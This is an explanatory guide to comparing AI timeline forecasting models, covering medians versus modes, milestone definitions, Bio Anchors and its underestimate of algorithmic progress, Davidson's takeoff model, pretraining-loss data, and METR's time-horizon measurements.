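# How to Compare and Choose Among AI Timeline Forecasting Models

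## What does an AI timeline model predict?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. An AI timeline model is an explicit calculation that turns data and assumptions into such an estimate. The forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, decides what level corresponds to the milestone, and calculates when the quantity will reach that level. Many people instead weigh the evidence in their heads. Convergence Analysis, a research group that gathered published timelines, calls these forecasts judgment-based and the calculated ones model-based.

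An AI timeline model predicts a range of dates with probabilities attached. Because the inputs are uncertain, the forecaster gives each one a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The simulated dates form a probability distribution. For example, Thomas Kwa sets ranges for eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In half of his simulations, AI does more than 99% of the work of AI research and development (R&D) by late 2032.

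### Median, mode and percentiles

Headlines seldom show a whole distribution. They quote one figure from it, and the choice of figure can move the date by years.

The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the chance is 10% and 90%, and the range between them is the 80% interval. The mode is the most likely year.

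Timeline distributions are lopsided, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The long tail makes the median later than the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, with smaller shares for every later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

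Many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) confused its most likely year with its median. The scenario describes a fictional company that builds a superhuman coder in 2027, and they took the title for the date by which the forecasters expected this to happen. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

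Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published their medians alongside the scenario, in *Timelines Forecast*. Lifland's median date for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040.

The confusion returned in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year (the mode) with a central date from the new model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians with medians. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.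 Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The forecasts did move later, by roughly two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, but the newspapers' comparison also included the gap between mode and median, which had existed all along.

The new date in those articles was the model's output with every input set to its median, which sometimes differs a good deal from the median of the simulations. The date also came from Lifland's inputs, which the website showed by default, but the articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view.

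A scenario contains much more than a date, and its other details can be far less probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, then had to fill in details they knew to be unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the story assigns to its AIs.

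### The formula that the models share

The simplest version of every timeline model rests on the same piece of arithmetic. Take a quantity that multiplies by a fixed factor *g* each year. If it stands at *Q* today, it will stand at *Q* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to the level that the milestone requires, and solving for *t*, gives:

time remaining = log(required level / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

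Put another way, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

In a December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. It then calculated when revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. At that growth rate, the 5,000-fold rise would take about 6.0 years (log 5,000 / log 4.1), until the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

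A second example tracks uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a group of workers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's median estimates as of August 2026:

- AI speeds up coding at leading companies 2x today, so the present level is 1;
- the quantity doubles every five months;
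- full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20x, so the required level is 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The present level of uplift has the largest effect on this calculation. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, and starting from there lengthens the wait to more than 44 months, into 2030. Raising the required uplift to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months because the wait depends only on the logarithm of the required level. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, shortens the wait by more than six months.

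Real models depart from the formula when growth is not constant. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a smaller probability to each taking 10% more. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 50 months at a constant pace, about 33 months in the accelerating case and about 80 months in the slowing case.

AI timeline models differ in the quantity they track, the level of it they require for the milestone, and how they let its growth change. Three kinds are most common. Compute-based models track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, and estimate how much of it the milestone needs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report made this estimate by comparison with the human brain. Time-horizon models track the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success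 rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Automation-based models track how much AI research AI itself does, or how much it speeds up researchers, and include the effect on the pace of further progress.

### Why two dates may not be comparable

Two forecasts can give different years and still be compatible, most obviously when they are for different milestones. The table gives the definitions that recur in this field. The definition of transformative AI follows Convergence Analysis, and the others come from the AI Futures Project.

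| Milestone | Meaning | Condition for counting it as reached |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI able to change society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did | The capability must exist; society need not have adopted it yet |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
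| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the computing budget, AI alone is as productive as human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | AI matches the top human researcher at choosing which experiments are worth running, and also qualifies as an AC |
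| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

The same forecaster will give different dates for different milestones on the same day. In January 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for Automated Coder (AC) and the start of 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Superhuman Coder (SC) is a stricter test than AC, so the difference between a 2025 forecast for SC and a 2026 forecast for AC doesn't measure how much a forecaster's view changed.

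Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. The two descriptions are close to equivalent. Convergence Analysis suspects that the second question's label, "full automation of labor", led people to think about adoption instead of feasibility. Whatever the cause, a 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a reason to put little trust in either date.

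Forecasts also depend on assumptions. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Later, supplementary documents from their group, the AI Futures Project, implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, the group's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

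Whether a forecast assumes no slowdown matters most when a slowdown is plausible. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A forecaster could truthfully call the milestone likely if nobody slows down but unlikely overall.

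In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The same post called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If that happens, a later arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong.

Some forecasts also assume no technical trouble. In his note for METR, Kwa expects any reasonable model to give a date of 2035 or earlier for superhuman AI researchers, unless there is a deliberate slowdown or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means something like compute and staff growing more slowly from about 2030, with no new architecture and nothing else useful for the companies to spend on. Someone who thinks such a wall is fairly likely could accept his model and still expect a much later date.

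The last thing to check is whether a date is a model's raw output or an all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's final view after adjusting that output by judgment. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for SC, but his final forecast was 2030. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch worked with him, and FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives their dates as January 2032 within the model and November 2033 all things considered.

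Adjustments can lengthen or shorten a timeline. In January 2026 Lifland moved his AC date about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. He moved his TED-AI date about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip making and on the wider economy. Such changes can be sensible, but the adjusted forecast then tests the forecaster's judgment as much as the model.

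When two forecasts predict the same milestone under the same condition, any remaining difference is real disagreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the group's November forecast and put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Epoch AI's 2023 review

In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published an early systematic comparison of AI timelines, covering five models and five judgment-based forecasts. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. They weighted each judgment-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecasters were to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Epoch AI scaled the weights to add up to 1 within each group and averaged them across the staff.

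| Forecast | Basis | 10% chance by | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | |
| Bio Anchors | Computation needed, judged from the brain and evolution | 2031 | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Base rates, counting past research as failed attempts | 2044 | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Spacing of past jumps in economic growth | 2042 | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 2060 | after 3000 | 0.03 |
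| Whole brain emulation | Feasibility of simulating a human brain | 2047 | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Judgments* | | | | |
| Samotsvety | Team of successful competitive forecasters | 2024 | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Users of a forecasting website | 2025 | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Personal forecast | 2026 | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Personal forecast | 2024 | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 738 AI researchers, 2022 | 2029 | 2059 | 0.08 |

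On average, the team found Bio Anchors the most compelling model and Samotsvety's the most compelling judgment-based forecast, but individual weights for Bio Anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Much of the disagreement was over how to weigh inside-view models, which build on detailed inputs such as computing power and algorithms, against outside-view models, which rely on broad historical base rates. Some staff weighted the two equally, and others preferred the inside view.

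Combining the forecasts gave a median of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Epoch AI warned against taking these dates at face value. The model average is sensitive to the weights and even more to the method of averaging, and the ten forecasts do not all predict the same milestone. Samotsvety, for instance, forecast when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, and the brain emulation model does not forecast transformative AI. The weights are more useful than the combined dates because they record which methods informed readers found believable at the time.

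Those weights depended mainly on how plausible the assumptions seemed and partly on past performance. Most of the staff knew and trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus as forecasters, and the brain emulation model scored low partly because its projections of computing power had already proved wrong.

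## How do compute-based models work, and where did they go wrong?

Compute-based models rest on the idea that an AI's capability depends mainly on its effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computation. For example, a new method that halves the computation needed for a given capability doubles a developer's effective compute.

The larger error in the best-known compute-based model was its forecast of how fast the supply of effective compute would grow, although critics argued a good deal about how much the milestone requires.

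### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published the Bio Anchors report in 2020. GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

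| Anchor | What sets the required compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | An AI with the capacity of a brain, learning tasks that last seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that last hours to weeks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that last up to years | 15% |
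| Genome | An AI with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% went to the possibility that the milestone needs more compute than any of these anchors suggests.

The three neural-network anchors get most of the weight in the forecast. They differ only in the horizon, the length of task the AI has to learn. Longer tasks increase the total computation needed for training because each example takes more. The evolution anchor is the strangest because it counts only the brains of nematodes, as Scott Alexander recalls in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 review of the report's record in Astral Codex Ten. These tiny worms are so numerous that Cotra could ignore all other animals.

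Together the anchors gave a median requirement of about 10^35 FLOP, according to an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten. That is about a trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Cotra then forecast how fast developers would close the distance, using three trends:

- spending on the largest training run, which she expected to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of GDP;
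- the price of computation, which she expected to halve every two and a half years;
- algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3x a year.

In yearly terms these are factors of roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, which multiply to 2.4. At 2.4x a year, twelve tenfold increases take 31 to 32 years, which runs from 2020 to about 2052. This hand calculation ignores Cotra's uncertainty, the faster spending growth she expected before 2025 and the ceiling she expected later, but its result is close to the report's median, which Epoch AI's 2023 review put at 2052 and Alexander puts at 2053.

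### What Davidson's model added

Cotra's growth rates do not depend on AI progress. But AI that can write code or design chips helps its developers build the next AI sooner. Tom Davidson's 2023 Takeoff Speeds model adds this effect.

Davidson replaced the single threshold with a range, from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. The "effective FLOP gap" is the ratio between the effective compute needed at the two ends. Existing estimates limit its size. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-4, which could do very few jobs, at about 10^24 FLOP, and a human-level AI at the Bio Anchors median of 10^35. An AI able to do 20% of jobs must lie in between. Davidson weighed seven considerations, including how animal behavior changes with brain size, and settled on a central estimate of 10,000 for the ratio.

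The model then simulates what happens as AI crosses the gap. AI that can perform more tasks brings in more revenue, so companies invest more in chips and research. AI also does part of that research. Hardware and algorithms then improve faster, which speeds up the growth of effective compute and raises the share of tasks that AI can perform again. Without this feedback, four tenfold increases at 2.5x a year would take about ten years.

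Davidson's median was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, but even that looked late to Alexander. He doubts that leaving out AI's help with its own development explains why Bio Anchors was late, since that help had barely begun to have effects when he wrote.

### The Crox audit

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Most of his corrections also apply to Bio Anchors. The table gives the yearly factors as Alexander reports them. The assumed figure for training compute is implied by the other two.

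| Yearly factor | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (spending, hardware price and length of training runs) | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The figure 3.6x appears twice by coincidence: it is the assumed growth of effective compute and the measured growth of training compute alone.

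Effective compute takes 1.8 years to grow tenfold at the assumed rate of 3.6x a year, and 0.97 years at the measured rate of 10.7x. Ten such increases take 18 years at the assumed rate and under 10 at the measured rate.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data center construction, but they left out the growth in the length of training runs. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in their forecast growth of effective compute, measured in logarithms. Correcting that input alone would have raised the growth to about 8x a year and cut the time for twelve tenfold increases from nearly 22 years to 13. Correcting only training compute would have cut it to 18 years.

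Those 22 years would end in 2042, a decade before the date in Bio Anchors, so the whole forecast cannot assume growth of 3.6x a year. Crox's write-up reports a wider gap, with growth of about 2.5x a year in the online version of Davidson's model and a measured rate of about 12x. At 2.5x, the twelve tenfold increases take 30 years, which fits the Bio Anchors date much better.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model estimates AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's audit shows that the growth rates only partly explain why the date moved earlier. The measured growth rates alone moved the online version's central date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Counting up from those systems instead of from the original threshold lowered the requirement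 for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. With both changes, the model gave late 2028.

Crox thought that pace could not last, because by about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. He therefore assumed that compute growth would slow from 2025 onward, and that algorithmic progress would slow to a lesser degree. His three scenarios put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of 2030. He calculated these dates in spreadsheets that omitted most of the feedback in Davidson's model, and he added AI's speedup of research by hand.

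### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this input and that many readers would want to change it. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured progress in image recognition. They rebuilt six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. The newest model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the required computation had halved roughly every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

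She then lowered this rate for two reasons. Image recognition has a simple benchmark that large groups of researchers can work on directly, but nobody had built a transformative AI, so nobody could optimize for one directly and gains would have to carry over from other tasks. She also thought that a transformative AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. A rate of 1.3x a year means a halving time of more than two and a half years.

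Her downward adjustment explains only about a third of the error, since the unadjusted 1.7x was still far below the measured 3.0x. Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on the task's difficulty. Matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the available improvements. Frontier AI is harder and has much more room for improvement.

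Several sources now support the 3x figure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tracked how quickly the price of a given benchmark result falls, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and found a remaining decline of about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Epoch AI's estimate and with a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At these rates, the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months.

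MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a very different estimate, finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by 16x to 60x a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after the main stage of training, and tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. One objection is that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. Later models could match those with far less compute, which is weak evidence of progress among the most efficient developers.

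The forecast date depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress the model uses. With training compute growing 3.6x a year, an algorithmic gain of 16x a year would make effective compute grow about 58x a year, or tenfold in about seven months. Estimates still differ most on algorithmic progress, the input that ruined Cotra's forecast.

### Three objections to Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI that would not be a steady gain in efficiency. Adding up engine power in 1900 would not have told anyone when airplanes would arrive. He also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. On either argument, the date would be earlier than Cotra's.

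The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's complexity obscured its simple assumption that Moore's Law (the long-running fall in the price of computation) would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had two more years of data than Cotra and thought algorithmic progress would be faster than she had assumed. He also found the model overconfident because Cotra had entered the rates for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values instead of distributions that changed over time.

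Hobbhahn's objection offers the clearest lesson to anyone building a model today, because a fixed input adds nothing to the spread of simulated dates, however uncertain it is. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them. But her published distribution gave only a 10% chance by 2031, so a reader would have seen the dates forecasters now discuss as a remote possibility. If the simulations had varied algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year, much more of the probability would have fallen in the 2030s.

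Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs determined the answer, but wrong about which ones. Alexander thinks the Moore's Law assumption mattered little, because AI seems on track to reach AGI before Moore's Law breaks down.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the anchors is harder to settle, partly because errors in the anchors change the forecast less than errors in growth do. Dropping every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. A compute requirement that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about three years if effective compute grows 10.7x a year, and by about eight years at the 2.4x that Cotra expected.

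### Does the corrected date vindicate the method?

Alexander thinks it largely does. The improvement in AI since 2020 came mostly from computation, as Cotra had expected, and researchers could express improvements in methods as a multiple of compute. If two of its inputs had been correct, her 2020 model would have given a forecast that still looks valuable six years later. He concedes that one bad input was enough to ruin the result.

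One objection to this verdict is that Cotra's forecast was wrong and Yudkowsky's informal argument for earlier dates was closer, so the report's length and care should count for nothing. Averaging several anchors helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not when the reasoning behind them has no connection to the answer, and the use of a count of worm brains suggests that it had none. On this view, the high and low anchors cancelled out by luck, which Alexander accepts may have been the case.

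The two sides also disagree about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander counts their arrival in 2024 as a bend in the trend, too small to be the new paradigm that Yudkowsky predicted. His opponents count it as that kind of change, because developers obtained large gains without the hundredfold increase in training compute that usually separates generations. Others answer that reasoning for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

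The agreement on 2030 is weak evidence for either side. AGI has not arrived, so the date can't be checked yet, and Alexander's test is that it "matches the current vibes". The people who hold that consensus view have seen the same data, and some of them learned from these models. Kokotajlo, for example, has praised Bio Anchors but used his own estimate of the compute required instead of its estimate.

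Crox made a similar substitution, which undercuts the claim that the whole structure survived. Correcting the growth rates gave him 2034. He reached 2030 by discarding the original threshold and measuring the distance from what AI could already do. The idea that effective compute grows by a measurable factor each year and that capability follows holds up. The biological estimate of how far effective compute has to grow has no comparable support, and nobody can check it until AI reaches the milestone.

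### Does compute still predict capability?

New data on this came in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measurement that companies usually keep secret. The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as compute rises, with each tenfold increase lowering it by less than the last. These patterns are called scaling laws.

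OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki writes that once OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

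In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, now at METR, and colleagues Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws predict a slight slowdown in the fall of loss when effective compute grows at a steady rate, so either OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining jumped or the measurement is misleading.

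OpenAI credits the jump mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and only in small part to work done by AI, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. An outside commenter, gw (2026), gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* and faults METR for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that was already available. This explanation fits the known dates and doesn't require AI to have sped up its own development, so the jump alone is poor evidence that the acceleration in Davidson's model has begun.

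The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the break.

Data from before 2026 pose a different problem for compute-based forecasts. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The improvement came from reasoning and from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

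Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on Anthropic's response to OpenAI.

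| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 score higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gain largely to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

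OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, so a forecasting model that counts all training compute can still explain part of the gain. But a unit of compute used for reinforcement learning does not raise capability by the same amount as a unit used for pretraining, and the ratio between the two is poorly known. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models.

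In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. He asks whether both speedups came from the start of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, each company got that speedup once, and a forecaster who expects another doubling of the pace would need a different reason for it.

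Raw compute has become a weaker guide for the same reasons. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, growth of 3.6x a year would bring the largest training runs to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26, many of them far less. Many of these are smaller models, so the largest runs may still be on trend, but the Claude models' capabilities depend heavily on methods that a FLOP count doesn't capture.

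A defender of compute-based models can classify all of this as algorithmic progress, and the arithmetic will still work. But the factor for algorithmic progress then accounts for any surprise only after it happens, so the model no longer predicts it. Over the six years since Bio Anchors, growth in effective compute has tracked the direction of AI well and its pace moderately well. Over two or three years, capability has risen quickly while pretraining stood still. Many forecasters have responded by extrapolating capability itself, most often the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

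## How do time-horizon extrapolations work, and what do they leave open?

A time-horizon extrapolation estimates when AI will reach a milestone by projecting the length of tasks AI can complete until it matches the length the milestone requires. It does not need an estimate of how much compute the milestone takes, which is the part of Bio Anchors that nobody can check. Most forecasts of this kind rely on METR's measurements for the present task length and its recent rate of growth. The forecaster has to supply the required length and the future shape of the curve.

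### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight.

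The measurement has three steps:

- People attempt the tasks against the clock. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts do not distort much. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.
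- AI systems attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure.
- For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones.

The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

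Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a *β* of about 0.86. An AI with that slope would succeed on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 12% of tasks ten times as long. An AI with a two-hour horizon can therefore still complete some longer tasks.

A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, because AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

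### How fast the horizon doubles

METR plots the logarithm of each AI's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

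Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so if a suite's tasks happen to be hard for their length, the estimated horizon is lower for every AI. This shifts the whole line down without changing its slope.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the previous version. The new estimates depend heavily on which years the trend line covers.

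| AI systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the systems from before 2023, so the top row uses their old measurements in both columns.

The usually quoted doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. Half of that drop comes from leaving out the slower years before 2023, and the other half comes from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

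The 2024 figure is based on the fewest AI systems. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January release, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3.3x a year for the original seven-month doubling time.

Later checks have mostly supported METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow, but weakened confidence in the horizon estimates themselves. METR had treated the time humans need for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) let those times vary in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

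At four months per doubling, an error of 2.3x moves a forecast date by about five months. An error that grows with task length would distort the forecast more, because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Those people would finish faster than typical professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the measured growth too slow.

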